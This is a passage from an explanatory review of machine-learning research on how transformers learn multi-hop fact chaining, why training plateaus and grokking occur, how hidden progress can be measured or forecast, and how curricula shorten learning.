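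The main cause seems to be the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues used the same first two relations in every four-hop question, the base number of training questions was enough. The number required rose quickly as they allowed more relations in those positions. But with the first two relations fixed, a network could memorise where they lead from each of the 100 starting people, which would shorten the chain. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of combinations from the effect of the number of hops.

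Easier questions helped much more when they came first. Yao and colleagues trained one set of models on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions, and finally on two-, three- and four-hop questions. They trained another set on a mix of all three lengths from the start, for the same total number of steps. In the larger dataset, staged training reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000, while mixed training still required 2 million. For three hops, staged training needed 40,000 questions instead of 200,000. The number of questions needed still grew with each hop.

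The poor result for mixed training seems to contradict the mixture theorem of Wang, Nichani and colleagues, but their theorem applies to a network with a separate output layer for each number of hops and attention weights that start at zero. In that network, harder questions cannot disturb layers that are not yet ready for them. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for every question and can start to memorise the answers to the hard ones. This may explain why the results differ, but neither group tested it. Wang, Nichani and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer that learned from a mixture, but its input contained every link and it had to learn only four hops among five items.

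### Which layer does which hop

Yao and colleagues studied how a successful model answered four-hop questions by replacing its internal activations with those from questions that differed in one person along the chain. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in deeper layers. The model therefore looked up the people in order, from shallower to deeper layers. With staged training, the lookups for early hops formed first, in the shallower layers, and those for later hops then formed in the layers above.

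Doubling is much harder when the facts are in the weights. Ben and Cho then have no positions of their own in the input where the network could work out the later part of the chain in advance. It would have to combine the relations themselves before knowing which person they apply to. Yao and colleagues prove that if attention does not depend on the starting person, the number of layers L must satisfy

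L ≥ k/(8pdH)

for some sets of relations, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the network and H the number of heads per layer. The required depth thus grows in proportion to k, not log k. For a network with the width and heads of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers, however, the formula requires no more than a single layer until k exceeds about 1.2 million. It does not explain why such a network spreads four hops over several layers.

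### Two hops long after memorisation

Even two-hop questions can take a long time to learn. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and 273,600 two-hop combinations of them. After 14,000 steps it had learned more than 99 percent of the training data, but it had never got more than 9.2 percent of new combinations right. Its accuracy on these approached 100 percent only after about 50 times as many steps. This delay is called grokking, and it also occurs when networks learn parity from a limited dataset. Here accuracy on new questions plateaus while the training loss is already low.

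In the final circuit, the lower layers look up the first fact and store its answer, the bridge entity, at layer 5. The upper layers use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact. Wang, Yue and colleagues could already read the bridge entity at layer 5 when the model had only memorised its training data, but it had little effect on the final answer. During the long delay, the model mainly developed the second hop.

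They explain the eventual change from memorising to the two-hop circuit by how much each solution has to store. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts. The two-hop circuit needs one copy of the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most another in the upper layers, so at most 80,000 in total. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and stronger weight decay did speed up the change, as did more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact instead of 7.2, the model answered 96.7 percent of new combinations correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of facts and examples together made no such difference.

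The long delay is therefore avoidable. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studies transformers that reuse the same layers, also reports that enough single facts and combinations can produce the circuit without long extra training. Some models that had grokked did not use the circuit, so a late rise in accuracy does not prove that a model has learned to chain facts.

### Facts that the upper layers never learn

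Wang, Yue and colleagues held back 5 percent of the facts from all two-hop training examples. The model learned these facts individually but never combined them with one another, even after 2 million steps. They argue that training does not push the upper layers to store a fact unless some training question uses it as the second hop. The lower layers store it, but the model finds the bridge entity only after the computation has passed those layers.

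In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying which of the two facts was held back. They also trained a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same four layers twice instead of through eight different layers.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Reaches 100% | 100% |
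| Held back | Used in two-hop training | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Held back | Stays near chance | 97% |
| Held back | Held back | Stays near chance | 84% |

The model struggles only temporarily with two-hop questions whose first fact was held back from two-hop training. It has to learn to represent the bridge entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's representation in one question with a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact. At first, the swap usually turned a right answer into a wrong one. Later, the answer stayed right after the swap, first for facts that appeared in two-hop training and then for held-back ones, and accuracy on the corresponding questions rose at the same times.

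When the second fact was held back, the ordinary model never recovered. The lower layers already find the answer to single-fact questions, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output and can't look up the fact when a two-hop question requires it. In a looped transformer, the second pass uses the layers that already store the fact. Looping helped less with a Llama-style architecture, which got 54 percent right when both facts were held back. It also helped less with natural-language facts from Wikidata5M, where the two architectures got 66 and 62 percent right.

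The division between lower and upper layers may be less clear in other models. According to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), other researchers have found cases where the final answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. However, the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar failure in LLaMA-2 models, which reliably recalled the bridge entity but often did not use it for the second hop.

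In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts written in natural language. The models could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately unless they wrote out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. One possible reason is that the familiar fact had already appeared in many contexts where it served as a second hop.

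*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed to combine facts even when they answered 97 percent of the single-fact questions correctly. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the pretraining data. These helped with new questions about people who appeared in those combined facts, but never with questions about anyone else.

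### Hops without written steps in frontier models

Large language models have nevertheless become much better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning first. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked them questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The questions combined unrelated facts, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the answer, and guessing the most common answer scored below 5 percent.

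| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46 and 18 percent. Filler gives a model more positions to compute with, but every position still passes through the same number of layers. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and could not entirely rule out hidden reasoning.

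OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani put 24 questions to it and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, with no reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the answer was the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differed only in how they identified the city.

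| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's middle two scores are too close to distinguish with 50 attempts each, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. This was an informal test with hand-picked questions.

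Models do much better when the links are in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop and repeated the problem and the tables, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra made no errors on a similar lookup task with up to ten hops. Doubling would cover ten hops in only about five layers, but large models have enough layers to go one hop at a time, so these scores do not show which method they use.

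Astra's improvement on stored facts might come from looping. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka discusses a press report, unconfirmed by OpenAI, that the model uses a looped transformer. Subramani suggests that looping would give a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, the same advantage that Zhang and colleagues found in their small networks. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but attributes its success mainly to better training methods and data.

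## Detecting progress during a plateau

A network that gets nearly every four-hop question wrong may have learned the first two lookups or none of them, and its loss can look the same either way. A progress measure is a quantity that changes while the overall loss is still flat, so it can distinguish these cases. It can be computed from the weights, the activations or part of the data.

Some quantities reveal progress during a plateau because the loss depends on what the components achieve together. In the two-factor model, both factors can grow tenfold while the loss hardly falls. In sparse parity, the Fourier gap shifts the weights on the hidden bits long before the error changes. It is less obvious what to measure in a transformer.

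### Attention that improves before the loss

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks to see what changes inside a network during a plateau. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 16, the answer begins 3, 8, 4.

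The network had one layer with one attention head and trained on new examples at every step. It soon learned to copy the first number, but then the loss plateaued and the network tended to repeat the same number. After about 50 steps, about 80 percent of its outputs matched the next output. Its hidden states (the activations from which it predicts each output) had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the final layer had little information to distinguish positions.

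Gopalani and Hu knew which inputs each output should attend to, so they could measure the share of attention on those inputs. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, the share increased noticeably while the loss barely fell, and the outputs became less repetitive.

They then scaled the attention on the correct inputs during training. Multiplying it by 10 from the start made the network learn the task sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer. They also gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one and kept them fixed. The remaining layers learned quickly, with no significant plateau. Supplying the trained MLP layer instead did not help, nor did supplying the trained embeddings and output layer. In this network, then, the plateau lasts mainly because attention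 is slow to learn. Gopalani and Hu leave open why it is slow, but the theory of sparse attention suggests one reason: untrained attention puts little weight on the relevant tokens.

Other tasks had different partial solutions. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence, it first learned to output the right items in the wrong order.

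Language models also go through a phase in which their hidden states are nearly parallel. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between hidden states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This phase comes so early in training that the similarity is unlikely to help much in tracking skills that appear later.

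### Measures built from a known circuit

Researchers can measure progress more specifically once they understand the finished circuit. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained on modular addition represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. This let them test how well the network solved the task with only those frequencies left in its output. They could also remove only those frequencies to see how far the network still relied on memorised answers.

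Both measures changed while the network still got most new sums wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes modular addition as a case where the parts of a circuit become visible before performance jumps. Because this is grokking, the flat curve is accuracy on new examples, not training loss.

Elhage and colleagues introduced a useful measure for induction circuits, the K-composition score. It estimates from the weights how strongly a later head's keys read from the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracks this score in a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer. According to *Embryology of a Language Model*, which studies the same model, composition between the previous-token heads and the future induction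 heads rose gradually from about step 2,000. The induction heads' attention to earlier matches changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500.

Heads can also start to compose for reasons unrelated to induction. In the same model, Wang and colleagues found growing composition between heads that predict common word sequences and nested brackets. A rising score therefore shows that two heads are becoming connected, but not what the connection does.

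### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Researchers can also look for progress in the loss by dividing it into parts. The simplest way is to plot the loss separately for each kind of example, such as each digit of a sum. This reveals a skill only if someone has already grouped the examples that need it. It can also fail when a single example needs several skills, because a change in one may cancel or hide a change in another.

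Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss by both example and direction in weight space, with a method they call POLCA. The directions are those in which the loss surface curves most sharply at various points in training. If a training step moves the weights by Δθ, the change in the loss on example x is approximately

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ (slope of L(x) along b) × (movement of Δθ along b),

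where the sum runs over the chosen directions b. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding up these contributions over time gives each example a separate curve for every direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Researchers tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, but the researchers gave the algorithm no information about which ones.

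| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups that changed late |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each output digit | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 97% | 36% |

Grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries, while POLCA found a group made up almost entirely of carries. "Late" means after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. Because this flat stretch comes after the main drop, the experiment shows that an average can hide learning, but it doesn't show that POLCA can detect an approaching drop.

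Kangaslahti and colleagues date each change by the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, even if it bends only slightly, so the last column counts late changes, which may not be abrupt. They also discard examples whose loss rises along a given direction, which removes almost half of the output digits on average.

In a 40-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the losses changed in opposite ways. Along one direction, for example, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that were items in a list, and at other times the reverse happened.

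POLCA needs no list of skills, but people still have to work out what each group has in common. It requires frequent snapshots of the weights and keeps only directions along which the loss fell over the whole run, so in its present form it is a way to study a finished run rather than monitor one in progress.

### Following the component tasks

If a composite skill uses subskills that a model can perform separately, researchers can test those subskills throughout training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composites. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts text in capitals, and their composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using a snapshot from roughly every 20 billion training tokens.

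Liu and colleagues propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order, with components before composites, even though nobody arranges the training data that way. They counted a task as learned at the first snapshot where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80 percent. Copying came first in all the models. Simple text operations followed, then changes of word form, then translation, with harder and composite tasks last. The rank correlation of these orderings between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

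Composite tasks appeared no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. A model can therefore sometimes do a composite task before it can do the components on request, perhaps because it solves the composite another way.

This order is only weak evidence that learning the parts helps a model learn the whole. Suppose a model applies two operations independently and gets each right 85 percent of the time. It gets both right only 72 percent of the time, so the composite passes an 80 percent threshold later even if neither operation helped the model learn to combine them. The order also depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best accuracy, the average correlation between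 models fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can pass this relative threshold early while still performing poorly on the task.

They also predicted the accuracy curves of composite tasks without using those tasks' test results. For each task, they averaged the model's activations just before it answers. They then estimated each missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages, since such tasks tended to have similar curves. Depending on the model, the estimates reached an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

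This R² is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape scores well even if it is too high or too low. When there were simple tasks alone to learn from, R² often fell only slightly, but the average error in predicted accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. Knowing how the components developed was therefore not enough to predict how well the model would do on the composite.

The predictions also don't give advance warning. The averages include only prompts the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the composite task at least sometimes. Snapshots 20 billion tokens apart are also too infrequent to show the earliest skills forming, since induction heads usually form within the first few billion tokens.

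### When a sudden gain comes from the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that sudden gains can come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then p¹⁰, so as p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the score for exact answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent.

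One of Gopalani and Hu's tasks shows this effect on a small scale. The network only had to repeat the first input number 16 times. Its accuracy plateaued briefly, which on its own would have suggested a delay, but its loss did not plateau.

The objection fails for their main task because the loss itself has a plateau, even though loss reflects every increase in the probability of the right answer. A similar test gives the same result for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues measured where the right token ranked among all 50,257 possible tokens, which would show even a move from last place to second. This rank improved abruptly at about the same time as the heads' attention scores, and accuracy followed slightly later. Measuring accuracy therefore made the delay look slightly longer but did not create the jump.

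The two-factor model shows that a drop in loss can be real even when a progress measure rises steadily. Whether the measure looks gradual also depends on its scale. Each factor in that model rises in a straight line during the plateau when plotted on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it stays close to zero before rising sharply. The same caution about metrics therefore applies to claims of hidden progress.

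### Why most measures need the answer in advance

Researchers can measure attention on the correct inputs only if they know which inputs are correct, and they can follow waves only if they know that the finished network uses them. A model with two layers of eight heads has 64 possible pairs of an earlier and a later head, and composition scores alone don't show which pairs will form an induction circuit. Researchers usually get this information by studying a network that has already learned the skill, which they can't do if no network has learned it yet.

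Measures that don't need this knowledge are usually less specific. Wang and colleagues measured the complexity of each head based on how much the loss rises when the head's weights change at random. Heads that ended up with similar roles had similar complexity curves, so an algorithm could sort them into types without knowing what they did. The researchers still needed other tests to identify the types.

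Even when a measure reliably changes before the loss, the change may not be what ends the plateau. It may reflect progress on a different skill, or some third change may cause both. Intervention can distinguish these possibilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing any explanation of a sudden change this way, after tracking the hidden quantities and modelling how they develop. In Gopalani and Hu's network, both the attention and the MLP layer have to change before the task is solved, so both could correlate with success, but only supplying the attention removed the plateau. Clamping provides the same kind of evidence for the parts of an induction circuit.

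### Forecasting the end of a plateau

A forecast must use only what someone could measure before the loss drops, and it must avoid false alarms in runs where the skill never appears. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form, but it gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied a signal that can be measured without knowing the circuit. Xu updated the network on one batch of training data and then another, then returned to the same starting weights and used the batches in the opposite order. The distance between the two final sets of weights, adjusted for the size of the updates, measures how much the order matters. It is zero if neither update changes the gradient for the other batch.

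The tasks were to translate short commands into sequences of actions and to track how deeply brackets were nested. Both produced grokking, as modular addition does. In 26 of the 27 runs where accuracy on new examples jumped, the signal rose before the jump. With low learning rates, it rose only 3 to 10 percent of the way through the wait, so it gave early warning but was little help in predicting when the jump would come unless one already knew how the two times were related.

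Strengthening the effect made the jump come about 32 percent earlier on commands and 50 percent earlier on brackets, but made no difference in modular arithmetic. Blocking the parts of each update that pointed away from the main path of training delayed or prevented the jump in all three tasks. This result is weaker evidence for the signal itself, because blocking parts of the updates could slow many kinds of learning.

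In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction would appear in individual runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random starts on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy from earlier text after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. In each run, the strength of a previous-token head had passed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier.

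Adding 975 steps to the time of this signal gave a forecast for each run, with a margin of error of about 150 steps either way. The forecast was within that margin in all 15 runs that Howe had held back for testing. Always guessing the middle of the range would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. The training loss could rank the runs just as accurately, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the drop was already under way.

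Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and less repetition and ten with a different artificial language. The forecasts were right in 19. But the 975-step gap depends on the speed of training, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the previous-token signal came after about 84 percent of the total wait. Multiplying the time of the signal by 1.19 therefore predicts when the wait will end better than adding a fixed number of steps does. Five further runs at a new learning rate fell within the range Howe had set beforehand.

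To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because they had only one layer or because their training text had no repetition. None of them set off the alarm. Previous-token heads never became strong in the models trained on text without repetition, which suggests that in this language these heads form only because induction depends on them.

Howe then changed the language so that knowing the previous token directly helped predict the next one. Previous-token heads now formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, giving a false alarm in each. Requiring some early improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms. In the ten models that did learn induction, the combined signal appeared about 1,900 steps before they learned it and ranked them perfectly by when they would do so. A component's growth is therefore a much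 better warning when there is also some sign that the network has started to use it for the skill.

Signals that do not depend on a known circuit fared worse in Howe's experiments on grokking. One seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs. It had mostly detected Howe's changes to training rather than that the skill was about to emerge.

In public snapshots of Pythia and two generations of OLMo models, previous-token heads also appeared before the ability to copy. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score was 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when the induction score was 0.02. By the next snapshot, at 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had reached 0.93. These snapshots are too far apart to test a precise forecast, and they include only one run for each set of training conditions. Howe's method also depends on knowing which earlier component to watch,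 which researchers know for induction but not for most of the skills developers would want to predict.

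## Curricula that start with easier inputs or single parts

Changing the training inputs can shorten a plateau without changing the network. A curriculum presents easier cases first, such as inputs for which one component is useful on its own. This may help because it adds easy examples that the training data would otherwise lack, or only because it changes when the network sees examples it would have seen anyway. Many experiments do not separate these two effects.

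### Biased bits reveal a parity

A single hidden bit of a sparse parity becomes informative if most bits are off. Let μ be the average value of each bit, again with −1 for on and +1 for off, so that the label is the product of the k hidden bits. The label multiplied by a hidden bit is a product of the other k − 1 bits, with average μᵏ⁻¹. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages gives the covariance between the label and that bit:

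μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹ = μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ²).

An irrelevant bit has zero covariance with the label. With six hidden bits and μ = 0.9, each hidden bit has a covariance of about 0.11. Only 5 percent of bits are on at this μ, so any five of the hidden bits are all off in 77 percent of inputs, and the label then equals the sixth.

| Average μ | Bits that are on | Covariance, 6 hidden bits | Covariance, 20 hidden bits |
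|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.023 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.112 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 0.998 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.004 |

A weak bias does little for a parity of many bits, while an extreme one leaves bits that almost never change.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, turned this into a two-stage curriculum. The network first trains on biased inputs, from which it learns which bits matter but not the whole function. If each of 100 bits has a 2.5 percent chance of being on, inputs with about 50 bits on almost never occur, and a network that fits the biased data still makes many errors on them. The second stage therefore uses unbiased inputs.

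They proved that a two-layer network can learn any parity of k bits this way, as long as k is even. The computation grows like a fixed power of the number of input bits n, whatever k is. Their better bound is about n³k⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The proof trains the two layers separately and uses convenient starting weights and an uncommon loss function.

Cornacchia and Mossel's experiments used ordinary training. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned a parity of 20 bits out of 100 in 16,000 epochs when the first stage used biased inputs with μ = 0.95. Without a curriculum, its accuracy was still at chance after 25,000 epochs. The error on unbiased inputs stayed at 50 percent during the biased stage and fell quickly after the switch to unbiased inputs. When the bias changed gradually, this error declined slowly to zero.

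The method can fail if the target behaves differently on biased and unbiased inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets that compute one parity when few bits are on and a parity of different bits otherwise. A stage with a fixed bias shows the network only inputs with roughly the same number of bits on, so it can leave out one of the two parities. For any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a target of this kind that noisy gradient descent fails to learn. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that changing the bias gradually would solve the problem, because training would then include inputs with every number of bits on.

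### The same examples in a different order

Cornacchia and Mossel's curriculum needs labelled examples with a bias chosen by the trainer, so its advantage could come entirely from the extra data. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) removed this difference by giving two learners the same dataset. A small fraction ρ of the inputs were sparse, with few bits on, and the rest were unbiased. One learner trained on the sparse inputs first and then on everything, while the other trained on everything in random order. The inputs could be sorted by counting the bits that were on, without knowing which bits mattered.

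Training on inputs in random order dilutes the useful signal. If 1 percent of inputs are sparse, the average gradient contains a hundredth of the signal that a batch of only sparse inputs would give, plus noise from the unbiased inputs. With 64 examples per batch, about half the batches contain no sparse input.

Abbe and colleagues proved that training on sparse inputs first can reduce the number of training steps. If fewer than about one input in n⁴ is sparse and at least six bits are hidden, the curriculum needs about n steps, while training in random order needs at least about n². The lower bound for random order applies to large batches with noise added to the gradients. The curriculum needs a very large dataset to contain enough sparse inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that it reduces the amount of data needed.

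In their experiments, however, the curriculum could save both examples and training steps. They trained all the layers of a deeper network together on a parity of 5 bits out of 100. In the sparse inputs, 1 percent of the bits were on. The curriculum saved the most examples when 1 percent of the inputs were sparse. As sparse inputs became more common, training in random order took fewer steps, while training with the curriculum took about the same number. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum was slower than random order.

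Results on targets with two terms were mixed. The curriculum helped with

x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆,

where the second term adds only one bit. When the second term was a product of six other bits, the curriculum sped up learning of the first term only. It hardly helped at all with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆). Abbe and colleagues concluded that starting with sparse inputs mostly helps a network learn the term with the fewest bits. Later terms may need further stages.

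### Training single parts first

Animal trainers often teach the parts of a task before the whole, which is called shaping. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) analysed shaping in a model of reinforcement learning, in which a learner receives rewards for good outcomes but no correct answers to copy.

The learner has several subskills, each of which turns an input into a score. For the composite task, it computes a weighted sum of the scores and chooses yes or no according to the sign of the sum. It makes T such choices in a row and updates itself only if all are right. An untrained learner guesses, so it gets all T right on average once in 2ᵀ attempts.

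Learning one subskill alone takes a time proportional to 2ᵀ⁻²/(T − 2). With two subskills, training on the composite task from the start multiplies this time by about

1/(c₁² + c₂²),

where each c is the subskill's starting weight times its correct weight. Suppose both weights start at their correct value of 0.71. Each c is then 0.5, and the composite task takes about twice as long as one subskill, so learning the two subskills separately saves nothing. But if the weights should be 0.99 and 0.13 and start the other way round, each c is only about 0.13, and the composite task takes about 30 times as long as one subskill. Learning the subskills first still takes only twice as long as learning one, plus a shorter phase to correct the weights. Shaping therefore helps most when the learner starts by giving weight to the wrong part of the task.

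Even without shaping, learning one subskill speeds up learning the other. The two share no weights, but a learner that improves at one makes better choices and receives more rewards, and every reward trains both.

Shaping also made learning more robust to noise. When updates to the combining weights were noisy but updates to the subskills were not, learners that trained on the subskills first could master a task that the others failed to learn. When the subskill updates were very noisy, both methods failed. Because the model has separate networks for its subskills and combines them by addition, its formulas do not apply directly to an induction circuit or a chain of lookups.

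Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, extended this kind of model to include pretraining and a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. An attempt earns a reward only if all T choices are right, so if each is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is Pᵀ. For six choices, raising P from 50 to 70 percent raises that chance from 1.6 to 12 percent. A supervised stage raises P and so shortens the plateau at the start of reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. In a version of their analytical model with several skills, the learner improved faster at a task combining some of the skills if it was already good at them, and reinforcement learning left the unused skills largely intact.

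### Subtasks inside a single input

A curriculum can also consist of examples within one input, from which a language model infers a task without changing its weights. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, tested this with the function

b^(aˣ) modulo 59,

where the model has to infer a and b from examples. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the first step gives 2³ = 8 and the second gives 6⁸ = 4 modulo 59.

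Each training input for the eight-layer transformers contained 24 examples. In one curriculum, the first ten examples showed powers of a, the next ten showed powers of b, and the last four showed the composite function. A comparison group trained on the same kinds of examples with the same weight in the loss, but each input contained only one function. The groups therefore differed in which examples appeared together in an input, but not in when the examples appeared during training.

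Both groups became fairly accurate on new combinations of a and b, but the curriculum group made fewer errors. It could often answer the first composite question in an input, before any composite answers had appeared, by combining what the earlier examples showed about a and b. The comparison group had no relevant information at its first question and improved as the input provided more examples.

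The two groups also seemed to compute the answer differently. In the curriculum group, a simple classifier could recover the intermediate value aˣ (modulo 58, which is enough to determine the answer) from the model's activations, most clearly in layers 5 and 6, but it could not do so reliably in the comparison group. Lee and colleagues then gave curriculum models subtask examples for one pair of numbers and composite examples for another. Models trained with four or eight composite examples per input failed and did not improve as they saw more composite examples, so they seemed to depend on the subtasks.

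With only four examples of each subtask and 16 of the composite function, the models relied less on the subtasks. The intermediate value was readable at the first composite question but much less readable at later ones, and the models improved slightly even when the subtask examples were wrong. Once an input contains enough composite examples, a model can learn the whole function from them, which reduces the benefit of building it from parts.

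### Curricula for multi-step reasoning

The hop-doubling curriculum showed that starting with shorter questions can make a long chain of lookups learnable. In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a more general condition for models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for success: a curriculum helps if its stages together take less effort than learning the final task directly.

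Suppose a solution has five steps with 100 options each. An untrained model choosing at random finds the full solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If the model learns one more step at each stage, it needs about 100 attempts to find each new step, or 500 in total. The trainer can start with short problems and lengthen them, or start with most of the solution given as a hint and gradually shorten the hint. Bu and colleagues proved that both methods can reduce the training required from exponential to polynomial. This reduction depends on the difficulty rising gradually, because a single very hard stage would account for most of the total.

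*Learning to Reason with Curriculum* lets the learner help choose what it practises. According to its sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the first paper proved that selecting problems based on the model's own performance makes learning more efficient. The sequel studies how a learner should design its own subproblems.

However, Bu and colleagues compare their curricula with training on the final task alone. A random mixture of short and long problems might save much of the same effort. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that learning requires simple examples in the data, but not that the examples must come in a particular order.

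Experiments on language models have given conflicting results. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on logic problems with proofs of a chosen depth. The number of training steps needed to reach 90 percent accuracy grew as a power of the depth. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps for simple if-then rules, but multiplied it by about six for a richer logic with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". A curriculum made training more efficient and more stable.

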